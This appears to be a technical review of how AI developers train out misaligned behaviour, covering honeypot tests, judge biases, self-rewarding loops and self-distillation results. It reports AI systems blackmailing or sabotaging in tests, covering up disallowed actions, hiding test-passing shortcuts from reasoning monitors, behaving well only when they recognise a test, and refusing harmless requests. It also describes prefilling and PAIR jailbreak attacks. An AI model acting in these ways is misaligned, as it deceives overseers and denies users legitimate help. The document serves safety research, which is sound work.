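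The researchers first trained on scenarios much like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, each giving the assistant a strong goal and an unethical shortcut, such as sabotaging a rival AI system. They sampled Claude's responses, had a judge remove those that took the shortcut, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens. This lowered the misalignment rate on the test only from 22% to 15%.

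Selecting transcripts by the score of Anthropic's preference model did even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think this preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations.

Next, the researchers had Claude write the responses with added instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up the assistant's role. They removed these instructions before training. Some instructions covered a single trait, such as honesty, transparency or deference to human decisions. The most effective one combined several, describing an assistant that admits uncertainty, opposes deception, objects openly to rules it finds unjust, and leaves the final decision to people. The judge again removed any response that took the shortcut. Training on the responses written with this combined instruction reduced misalignment to about 3%, and increasing the data from about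 29 million to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried the opposite of context distillation. They left an instruction to be ruthless in the training prompt, followed by well-behaved responses. They report that this lowered misalignment more than context distillation did. Based on the earlier formula, the reason may be that a model told to stop at nothing gives fewer acceptable answers, so −ln α is larger and training has more to correct.

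### The difficult-advice dataset

Training on near copies of a test makes the test less informative, so Kutasov and colleagues looked for training data that didn't resemble the honeypots. In their most effective dataset, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. One user designs security for a regional power grid, where some cyberattacks move too fast for a human to approve each response. The user asks how far to raise the limit on automated responses. Claude declines to name a number, explains why people with operational responsibility should choose it, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving automation more authority.

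The researchers generated the data in six steps.

1. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and act, into sections that separate prompts could address.
2. They generated situations in which a user wants help with a difficult problem with moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Claude drafted the prompt.
4. Claude reviewed the prompt and rewrote it, for example to remove background that a real user would leave out.
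5. Claude answered with an added system prompt that encouraged responses in line with the constitution.
6. Claude reviewed the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution in view and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

They chose Claude Sonnet 4 to write the data because Claude Opus 4, though more capable, behaved worse in this kind of scenario, so the examples it wrote by default would have been worse.

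With 3 million tokens of this data, Sonnet 4's misalignment rate fell to about 1%, the same as with 85 million tokens of honeypots. Leaving out step 4 raised the rate to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, only slightly below the 22% before any training.

That last result is surprising because the responses without step 6 still came from a model with a helpful system prompt, and similar prompts had worked well on the honeypot data. But the honeypot data closely matched the test and had about ten times as many tokens. With a small dataset about a different kind of situation, an added instruction was not enough, and nearly all the benefit depended on the rewrite.

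### Do reasons matter more than actions?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that Claude learns more from seeing why an action is right than from seeing the action alone. Claude saw these reasons only in explanations the user could read, since none of these datasets included the model's private reasoning.

The honeypot experiment supports part of this. Every training response in both conditions avoided the unethical shortcut, so that choice alone can't explain the drop from 15% to 3%. Dataset size doesn't explain it either, because the pattern held in a subset of comparisons where each dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts. Responses written under the combined instruction also focused more on ethical obligations, as the researchers intended.

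But the instruction also told the assistant to be open, to object through proper channels and to defer to people, so it probably changed what the assistant did after turning down the shortcut as well as how it reasoned. In one published example written with the instruction, the assistant plans to document the situation and raise its concerns. The assistant also gives reasons in the example written without the instruction, where it explains that sabotage would compromise its integrity.

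The filter may also have changed which scenarios reached the training set. The judge removed responses in which Claude took the shortcut by default. If the instruction led Claude to behave well in some of those scenarios, it would have returned them to the data, and Claude had the most to learn from them. The training sets could therefore have covered different scenarios even with equal numbers of transcripts, and part of the improvement from 15% to 3% could have the same source as the gain from replacing failures in *GR-SAP*.

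The ablation of step 6 is even harder to interpret as a test of whether the reasons matter. A rewrite can improve the explanation, but it can also correct bad advice, change the tone, or remove habits repeated across thousands of first answers. The final rewrite mattered a great deal in this pipeline, but the ablation doesn't show which of its changes were responsible. A cleaner test would keep the prompts and decisions fixed and edit only the explanations, perhaps replacing them with irrelevant text of the same length. Kim and Kim came closer to this with refusals by separating the stock sentence from the reasons, but they mainly found an effect on over-refusal.

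Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained base models, which have not yet learned to act as assistants, on model-written texts about the constitution and on fiction about AI systems behaving well. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations. Training on a large, well-constructed set of these texts cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail or the other test scenarios. The stories narrate the characters' reasons and feelings, which ordinary conversations rarely do. But the researchers are unsure which features matter, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

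### How far the gains reach

A low honeypot score is useful only if the model also behaves well elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues checked this with automated audits covering a broader range of misbehaviour. Training on synthetic honeypots nearly eliminated misalignment on the honeypot tests but did not reduce it on the audits. The model trained on difficult advice did best overall on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the audits of the experimental models are better evidence.

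What Claude learned from the advice data carried over from conversations to tasks in which it acts by itself, and the improvements from the supervised stage survived later RL. In its proposal for "model spec midtraining", Anthropic also observes that fine-tuning on demonstrations can fail in situations unlike those in the training data.

Seven months later, in December, Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was more sober, saying that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It mentions unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5, so those methods had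 evidently not ruled out such failures.

The two accounts can both be right. Kutasov and colleagues compared datasets under controlled conditions, mostly on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and showed that some transfer much better than others. Lindsey judged how alignment training generally turns out in practice, where users and tasks present far more situations than any audit. One of the May results supports the later warning. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Adding high-quality conversations to the training data did not close the gap, and it was still there in Opus 4.5.

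## What happens when the judge shares the model's preferences?

In most of the methods described so far, a judge or classifier makes the final decision about what enters the training set. Every judge makes mistakes, and the damage depends partly on how many it makes, but more on whether it tends to approve the faults the model tends to produce.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose a model refuses some type of harmful request properly 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it opens with a warning and then gives the harmful steps anyway. The developer samples two answers to each prompt and trains on the one the judge prefers. Both answers are faulty 1% of the time, and then the judge's choice makes no difference. In 18% of cases, one answer is sound and the other faulty. If the judge picks the sound one with probability c, the faulty share of the training targets is

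0.01 + 0.18(1 − c).

One judge might detect that the warning changes nothing but still make random errors, another might miss the fault, and a third might treat the warning as a sign of care.

| Judge | Picks the sound answer | Faulty targets, one verdict | Faulty targets, majority of five verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips at random | 80% | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| Doesn't notice | 50% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
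| Prefers the fault | 20% | 15.4% | 18.0% |

Asking the judge five times and taking the majority verdict helps when its errors are random, because independent errors tend to cancel out. Majority voting makes the third judge worse, because it removes the occasional error that let a sound answer through. The first and third judges are also equally consistent, so a developer can't tell them apart by checking whether repeated verdicts agree.

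More data has the same effect as more verdicts. A preference model trained on the first judge's verdicts will score sound answers 1.39 points (ln 4) above faulty ones, and one trained on the third judge's verdicts will score them 1.39 points below. Extra comparisons make both estimates more precise, even though the third judge's is wrong. If the developer repeated the process and the trained model reproduced the selected mix exactly, three rounds with single verdicts would take the faulty share from 10% to 0.8% with the first judge and to 34% with the third.

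When the same model writes and grades responses, it is likely to make the same errors in both roles. A model that writes harmful steps and treats a warning as making them acceptable will probably also accept them when grading. *Teaching Claude Why* may include an example of this, since its preference model filtered less well than a judge did.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme version, in which a response's score is its log-probability under the current model. In the earlier wifi example, the model gives cracking instructions 50% of the time, a warning followed by instructions 30%, a bare refusal 18% and an explained refusal 2%. If each is treated as a single possible answer, and DPO-style training fits the score differences exactly with β set to 1, each new probability is proportional to the square of the old one. The harmful share rises from 80% to 91%, and the explained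 refusal falls to 0.1%. Real judges can do better because they read the answer and apply grading instructions.

### One model as writer and grader

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model to both write and grade answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 model-written examples of grading, keeping only gradings that ranked the answers in the same order as people had. The fine-tuned model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of five three times. The researchers averaged each answer's scores, paired the best answer with the worst, trained the model on these pairs with DPO, and repeated the process with the improved model.

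On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general instructions, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 9.9% before the DPO rounds, 15.4% after the first and 20.4% after the second. The final score put it ahead of Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4 at the time. Its grades also came to match human rankings more closely. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, which led Yuan and colleagues to conclude that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge. They also expected the effect to level off.

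The process did not depend entirely on the model's own judgement, because human rankings had shaped the grader and GPT-4 judged the final models. The result also gives little evidence about safety, because the grading instructions awarded points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none for avoiding harm. A complete set of cracking steps would probably have scored higher than a refusal. Averaging three scores would not have fixed this, for the same reason that five verdicts did not help in the table.

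Later work looked for ways to improve the grader. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that the earlier methods perform poorly in mathematics and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that if the writer improves and the judge doesn't, the judge's feedback stops being informative and the writer learns to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. Meta-Rewarding addresses this by having the model grade its own gradings and training it on the better ones. It also includes a correction for the tendency to favour long answers. Grading the gradings can make the judge more careful, but if the model treats warnings as an excuse for harmful steps, that error could persist in its answers, its grades and its grades of those grades. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey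 of automated evaluation, warns that accurate rewards are hard to ensure when the same model writes and grades.

### Measuring self-preference

If a model picks its own answer over another model's, the model may be biased, or its answer may be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to distinguish these two explanations. Twenty models answered 100 everyday prompts, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated answers within a quarter of a point of each other as equally good.

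Each of the 20 models compared its own answer with an equally good one from another model. It saw the pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only the cases where it picked its own answer both times. From that rate they subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the same model picked a designated answer when neither answer was its own.

| Judge | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
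|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the 20 models favoured themselves, nine favoured other models and three showed almost no bias. Strong judges weren't reliably fairer. Of the 13 models that could pick the better answer in at least 80% of clear-cut pairs, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points and four favoured other models by more than 8 points. Several of the other seven did little better than guessing on clear-cut pairs, so their bias scores mean little.

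The baseline corrects for less than Yang and colleagues suggest. Their definition counts each pair of outside answers once in each order, so the baseline is effectively half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both. This corrects for judges that choose by position, but not for a judge that likes numbered lists and also writes them. Two AI judges also decided which answers were of "equal quality", although human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels in about 80% of deliberately difficult cases.

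*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a medical study by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), compares how different judges rank the same answer, so it doesn't need answers of equal quality. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. The study measures bias as the average rank an answer gets from the seven other judges, minus the rank it gets from the model that wrote it.

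All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers revealed who wrote each answer, the bias fell only slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions, so the judges were probably responding to style or to the kind of reasoning they use themselves. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges overrate text they find predictable, which would make a real judge a little like the log-probability scorer.

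Simple win rates would have hidden much of this bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked it highly, and its bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of the others, but that was still higher than the other judges ranked it.

The two studies reach different conclusions about how common self-favouring is, and they differ in too many ways to say why. They tested different models on different kinds of prompt, and one compared a judge's choices with its own baseline while the other compared them with a panel's. A developer therefore has reason to measure self-favouring in the particular judge on the particular task. Self-favouring may also depend on the judge's size. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared judges' verdicts with the pooled verdicts of three other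 models. Qwen2.5-0.5B overstated its own win rate by 41.7 percentage points, and the 14-billion-parameter version by 2.1.

### What this means for safety grading

In a self-training loop, the same model often writes all the candidate answers and judges them. A general bias toward its own work then can't affect which one it picks, because it wrote them all. The danger in the worked example comes from a preference for one kind of answer over another, which neither study measures directly.

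Self-preference matters more when a developer mixes sources, for example by comparing the model's answers with human rewrites. It can also matter when the filter uses a pass mark, because the absolute score then decides which answers are kept. A judge's rankings and scores can show opposite biases. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. It would therefore favour its own answers when ranking, but might reject too many of them when filtering with a fixed pass mark.

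Neither study tested how judges grade answers to harmful requests. A more relevant test would give the judge answers whose faults people have labelled, and check whether it misses faults in its own answers more often than in other models' answers.

Comparing judges also can't reveal an error they all share. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, a larger effect than the average self-preference. Longer answers may have been better, but the judges' rankings alone can't establish that, and physicians had not finished reviewing the answers.

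In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that models from different companies make the same error. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and asked people and models to choose between versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time on average, while people chose it about half the time. The models also favoured vague answers more than people did. A judge with a bias towards vagueness would let through the generic statements of concern that Meta's team saw when it trained *Llama 2* with safety instructions.

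### Grading the reasoning

A judge that reads a model's written reasoning as well as its answer can catch a bad plan behind an innocent-looking result. But if training rewards the model for reasoning that looks good, the model can learn to leave the bad plan out of its reasoning.

Google measured this effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, that exposed the model's written reasoning to training pressure. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage describing this run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The company looked for shortcuts, which earn the score without doing the task as intended, such as code written only to pass the tests. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts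 the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the scorer couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests that the model left them out because the scorer could see its reasoning. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

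This was RL, but filtering a dataset can introduce the same bias. Suppose 20% of sampled solutions take a shortcut, and the reasoning fails to mention it in 11.2% of those cases. Rejecting every solution whose reasoning mentions a shortcut would reduce shortcuts to 2.7% of the accepted data, but each remaining shortcut example would teach the model to take a shortcut without saying so. The filter would do less harm if it judged only the solution and left the reasoning for monitoring. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has also exposed written reasoning to grading pressure, which the commentary lists among the issues in the company's August report.

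A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being trained or tested, so a good response doesn't prove a good motive. OpenAI says such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

### Checks on the judge

Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several model families. In the worked example, a majority vote of three judges that each pick the sound answer 80% of the time would reduce the faulty share from 4.6% to 2.9%, provided their errors are independent. If they all make the same errors, voting doesn't help. A second model from the same company is a poor substitute, because judges in the medical study favoured their family's answers about as much as their own. The study couldn't fully separate self-preference from family preference, but it gives no reason to trust a judge from the same family. Even judges from different families share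 a preference for flattering answers.

Low self-preference doesn't guarantee independence either. *Beyond the Surface* reports that training two different models on the same dataset reduced self-preference in both. If this happened because their answers and preferences became more alike, the two would make a worse pair of judges, even though each showed less self-preference.

Written criteria have a mixed record. Yang and colleagues made judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average across four biased models, although LongCat-Flash-Chat accounted for more than half of the improvement. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse. In the medical study, the bias was almost the same with criteria (1.22 places) as without (1.26).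 But those judges could ignore their own scores when they ranked the answers, whereas Yang and colleagues computed the verdict from the separate choices.

For safety data, a narrow criterion is probably better than a broad one. A judge asked "Does this answer contain steps for getting into the network?" is less likely to be swayed by a reassuring warning than one asked "Is this answer responsible?" A narrow criterion also gives a human reviewer something definite to check, but it can't catch a harm that nobody thought to list.

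A separate safety classifier, such as Llama-Guard or WildGuard, doesn't share the writing model's habits to the same extent. But it has its own blind spots, and selection favours responses that fall into them. Its errors may also lean in one direction. Kumar and colleagues' judge, for example, nearly always erred by labelling harmful responses safe. A developer who uses the same classifier to select data and to score the finished model, as *GR-SAP* did, won't see the faults the classifier misses. Using a different one for the final test is an easy improvement.

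Retraining a grader on counterexamples is another partial remedy. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs to the training data in which the flattering, vague or padded version was labelled as worse. The grader's disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The method works only for biases that someone has already identified.

Human audits can find the others, and they're much more informative if people read rejected answers as well as accepted ones. In the worked example, the judge that errs at random leaves faults in 4.6% of the accepted answers and 15.4% of the rejected ones. For the judge that prefers the fault, the figures are reversed. Reading 300 answers from each group would reveal about 14 faults in one and 46 in the other, which is enough to show whether the judge prefers the fault. Rarer faults need larger samples.

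Yang and colleagues estimate that having three people rate each of 2,000 ordinary answers would cost $5,000 to $7,500, compared with $78 for their two AI judges. At that rate, the audit of 600 answers would cost roughly $1,500 to $2,250, though experts on dangerous subjects would charge more. A developer can make better use of the budget by sampling mostly answers on which different judges disagree, as long as the sample also includes some on which they agree, since that's where shared errors are. Human raters have biases too. In the preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of two answers had list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time.

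Finally, developers can test the trained model in situations unlike its training data, as Kutasov and colleagues did in their broader audits. The scoring must also change, because a judge that accepts responses containing a warning followed by harmful steps will accept them in unfamiliar situations too. When the model acts on its own, a program can sometimes check what it did, such as whether it deleted a file or sent a threatening email, and leave its explanation out of the score.

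## Should the examples come from the model itself or from a stronger one?

An outside judge can catch faults that a model overlooks in its own answers. A developer can also have an outside model write the answers, which researchers call distillation. The model that writes the examples is the teacher, and the model being trained is the student.

A stronger teacher can supply behaviour that the student lacks. If the student can't produce a good answer to some kind of harmful request, even with a helpful instruction, its samples contain nothing worth selecting. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limit. It assumes that the student kept some knowledge of safety from earlier training, which a base model may not have.

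But a stronger model's answers also include its phrasing, way of reasoning and mistakes. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, imitating a larger model made Llama 3.1 8B much worse at other tasks. A more capable model also isn't always better behaved, which is why Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write their advice data instead of Opus 4.

### The safety tax

Safety training often weakens a model's other abilities. Lee and colleagues call this loss the safety tax, a name they credit to Huang and colleagues. SafeChain is a public set of 40,000 prompts with answers and reasoning from a much larger DeepSeek model. Training Qwen3-0.6B on it lowered the model's average on four reasoning benchmarks from 44.95 to 39.86. The model's safety average, which combines three harmful-response rates with the refusal rate on harmless questions (lower is better), improved only from 48.22 to 45.27.

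A likely cause is a mismatch between the data and the model. SFT raises the probability of every token in a target response, but only a few of them decide whether the response is safe. The rest reflect the habits of whichever model wrote it. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that training on another model's answers pushes the student towards reasoning patterns it wouldn't naturally produce, which can damage its general reasoning.

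Lee and colleagues used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, to measure how much the training data differs from what the student model would write. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Qwen3-1.7B's own steered refusals had a perplexity of 1.55 under that model, while STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples that a larger teacher wrote and a judge selected, had a perplexity of 7.35. Repetitive text also has low perplexity, so the gap doesn't measure mismatch alone.

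A swap between two models of similar size gives better evidence. Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B each wrote safety data under a refusal instruction, and each then trained on the other's data. Qwen3's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points, compared with half a point when it trained on its own data. The R1 model also reasoned worse after the swap, but its safety average improved by 14.3 points with Qwen3's data, compared with 8.0 with its own. Training on another model's data can therefore harm reasoning more than training on a model's own data, yet improve safety more.

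Even a model's own answers can become a poor match for it if someone edits them. When Lee and colleagues deleted the reasoning from the refusals but kept it in the harmless answers, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model's reasoning average fell from 67.6 to 64.1 and its safety average worsened from 19.1 to 33.7. Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning average also fell, although its safety average improved slightly.

### When a model's own answers are the closer target

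Lee and colleagues add an instruction such as "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt" to harmful requests, and call this instruction refusal steering. They add no instruction to harmless requests, and they use the safety classifier to filter the answers to both kinds of request.

On harmless prompts, this gives the acceptable target closest to the student, its own accepted answers. On harmful prompts, steering changes the mix of refusals, so a teacher's answers could in principle be closer. Let λ be the share of harmful prompts. Let T₀ and T₁ be the teacher's average KL divergence from the student's own accepted answers, on harmless and harmful prompts respectively, and let S be the divergence that steering adds on harmful prompts. The teacher's targets then lie further from the student, on average, by

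(1 − λ)T₀ + λT₁ − λS.

Self-generated data is closer whenever this is positive. In the earlier wifi example, the student's accepted answers were 90% bare refusals and 10% explained ones, and the instruction made the split even, so S is 0.51. If 90% of a teacher's refusals are explained, T₁ is 1.76. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the teacher's data is further away by at least 0.62, however the teacher responds to harmless prompts. But if the teacher refused in exactly the student's default way, T₁ would be zero, and the student's steered data would be closer only if T₀ exceeded 0.51.

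S is hard to compute over all possible responses, so Lee and colleagues bound it. Their bound uses the ratio of each accepted answer's probability with the instruction to its probability without it. If V is the variance of this ratio over the student's accepted answers, divided by the square of its mean, then S is at most the average of ln(1 + V) over harmful prompts. In the wifi example, the ratio is 2.5 for bare refusals and 22.5 for explained ones, so V is 1.78 and the bound is 1.02, twice the true value. If the instruction made every accepted answer more likely by the same factor, V would be zero and steering would add no divergence.

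As with filtering, the target closest to the model's existing behaviour may not be the best one. In the example, the teacher is further from that behaviour because it explains more of its refusals.

### Results by model size

Lee and colleagues trained each of seven models on data it had generated itself and on several alternatives. Each cell below gives the safety average (lower is better), then the reasoning average (higher is better).

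| Model | Before | Own data (ThinkSafe) | SafeChain | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 / 45.0 | 29.7 / 44.0 | 45.3 / 39.9 | 41.9 / 41.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 / 64.9 | 17.4 / 64.4 | 37.6 / 60.9 | 25.6 / 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 / 74.5 | 5.1 / 77.2 | 31.6 / 73.9 | 20.4 / 74.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 / 76.1 | 4.5 / 78.4 | 29.4 / 78.7 | 15.4 / 78.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.2 / 53.8 | 42.2 / 57.3 | 45.8 / 53.5 | 47.7 / 52.2 |
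| R1-Distill-7B | 43.7 / 69.2 | 29.5 / 69.6 | 38.0 / 69.3 | 38.0 / 68.2 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 / 67.7 | 19.1 / 67.6 | 33.7 / 64.1 | 13.6 / 64.5 |

A teacher that reasons better doesn't automatically provide safer examples. Models trained on their own data all became safer, and none lost more than a point in reasoning. Training on SafeChain, whose examples come from such a teacher, made the three larger Qwen3 models less safe. Qwen3-4B's harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, rose from 8% to 41%.

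Teacher data did better than the model's own data on some measures. On Qwen3-8B, both teacher datasets raised the reasoning average by about 2.5 points, slightly more than the model's own data did. On the 8-billion-parameter R1 model, STAR-1 gave the best safety average. However, the model also lost three points on reasoning and refused 12% of harmless questions, compared with 1.6% after training on its own data.

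The comparison may also understate what teacher data can do. Lee and colleagues trained a small set of added weights for every method, and training those weights on a thousand STAR-1 examples may not change a model much.

### Scoring fresh responses token by token

Fu and colleagues argue that self-generated data solves only part of the problem, because SFT still trains the student on fixed responses, which soon become off-policy. Their method, OPSA, has the student generate a new response to each prompt during training, with no added instruction. It then runs the same response through a frozen copy of the original model, with a safety instruction placed before the prompt. At each token of the response, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards those of the frozen copy.

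For a response y to a harmful prompt x, with c the instruction, π the student and p₀ the frozen copy, the loss is

Σₜ KL( p₀(· | c, x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ),

where y₍<t₎ is everything before token t. In the main experiments, Fu and colleagues average this with the same divergence in the opposite direction. Harmless prompts get the same treatment with an instruction to be helpful.

Suppose the student would start its answer to the wifi request with "Sure" 80% of the time and "I" 15% of the time, while the instructed copy would use "Sure" 5% of the time and "I" 90%. The remaining 5% is the same for both. The divergence at this token is 1.47, so the student receives a strong correction. Where the two agree, the divergence is near zero and the student's behaviour stays the same. On 500 responses from Qwen3-0.6B to harmful prompts, Fu and colleagues found that the divergence peaked in the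 first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was especially high at words such as "Sure" and "Certainly", and SFT has no way to concentrate on these positions.

OPSA uses no filter, so everything depends on how well the instruction works. To choose one, Fu and colleagues define the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful prompts on which the instruction turns the frozen model's unsafe answer into a safe one:

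TFR(c) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ) is unsafe and f(c, xᵢ) is safe ].

Here N is the number of harmful prompts, f gives the model's response when it always picks the most likely next token, and 1[…] is one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. GPT-5.5 wrote 30 candidate instructions, and Fu and colleagues trained models with three of them. For Qwen3-0.6B, the flip rates were 11%, 71% and 78%, and the harmful-response rates on HarmBench after training were 73%, 11% and 5%. The ranking also held for two other models.

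That is weak evidence for a general rule. With three instructions, a perfect ranking arises by chance one time in six, and the other models aren't independent tests, because the same three instructions ranked in the same order by flip rate on each. Fu and colleagues' detailed results also contradict their claim that over-refusal didn't rise with the flip rate. From the weakest instruction to the strongest, Qwen3-0.6B's refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts rose from 0.3% to 24%, and Qwen3-1.7B's from zero to 19%.

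The flip rate doesn't measure responses to harmless prompts, and it scores a curt refusal the same as a helpful one, so selecting instructions by flip rate favours strict ones. The winning instruction tells the model to refuse briefly and not to offer a safer or educational alternative. A better selection rule would also include tests on harmless prompts, as Qwen3 models did when they revised their own safety guidelines.

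### What fresh responses gain and cost

Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with ThinkSafe on the same prompts, this time training all the weights. The first number in each cell is their safety score, which is 100 minus the average of three harmful-response rates and two over-refusal rates, so higher is better. The second is the average score on five mathematics, science and coding benchmarks.

| Model | Before | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
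|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 / 51.7 | 82.7 / 44.3 | 88.2 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 / 71.4 | 89.9 / 67.8 | 92.9 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 / 84.0 | 96.1 / 83.3 | 96.4 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.8 / 61.2 | 69.2 / 57.6 | 78.1 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.0 / 73.0 | 90.8 / 71.1 | 93.1 / 71.8 |

On average, OPSA scored 4.0 points higher than ThinkSafe on safety and 3.0 points higher on reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B lost more than seven points of reasoning when ThinkSafe trained all the model's weights on its own data, compared with one point in the original experiment, which trained only a small set of added weights. The benchmarks differ, but training only the added weights probably explains much of why Lee and colleagues saw so little loss of reasoning.

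Fu and colleagues attribute OPSA's advantage to on-policy training, but OPSA differs from ThinkSafe in two other ways. It trains on the instructed copy's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas SFT uses only the sampled token, and it adds the helpful instruction on harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues have evidence that training on the full probabilities matters by itself. They kept their fixed dataset, with no fresh responses, but trained Qwen3-0.6B to match the frozen model's full probabilities on harmless prompts. The safety average improved from 29.7 to 26.4 and reasoning from 44.0 to 45.5.

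That variant took 3.45 hours, including the time to generate the data. In the same study, on-policy self-distillation, the technique OPSA builds on, took 37.2 hours of training and reached a safety average of 28.9 and a reasoning score of 45.7. GRPO took 21.3 hours and reached 37.0 on safety and 45.7 on reasoning. For a small model that can already refuse when told to, a fixed dataset nearly matched the results of training on fresh responses, in much less time.

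OPSA resisted some attacks better than others. It worked best against prefilling, where the attacker writes the beginning of a compliant response and the model continues it. No prefilling attack succeeded on Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-8B. But against PAIR, where another model keeps revising the harmful prompt, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

### Cheaper supervision and written policies

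In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for inefficiencies in this kind of training. The longer the student's unsafe response runs, the less often the instructed copy can steer it to a safe ending, so EOPSA cuts responses off at 128 tokens at first and allows up to 1,024 once the copy can steer at least 75% of them to safety. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence, but roughly half of that portion came from differences unrelated to safety, such as a change of article. EOPSA therefore trains only on tokens where the copy turns towards refusing, questioning the user's intent or naming a risk, which left about seven tokens per response on Qwen3-1.7B.

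Their tests also provide a new comparison of the earlier methods. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts the model handled safely, the share of harmless prompts it refused, and its average reasoning score.

| Model | Before | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe | OPSA | EOPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.4 / 0.2 / 62.8 | 88.3 / 22.8 / 57.3 | 79.5 / 2.6 / 60.3 | 88.7 / 10.6 / 59.9 | 91.2 / 6.2 / 61.7 |
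| Qwen3-4B | 71.4 / 1.2 / 74.7 | 92.8 / 13.2 / 72.6 | 93.0 / 2.8 / 74.1 | 96.7 / 6.4 / 73.6 | 98.1 / 6.2 / 74.3 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 45.2 / 1.4 / 66.7 | 92.0 / 29.2 / 66.3 | 70.4 / 4.2 / 64.8 | 93.4 / 12.6 / 65.7 | 96.1 / 14.6 / 66.7 |

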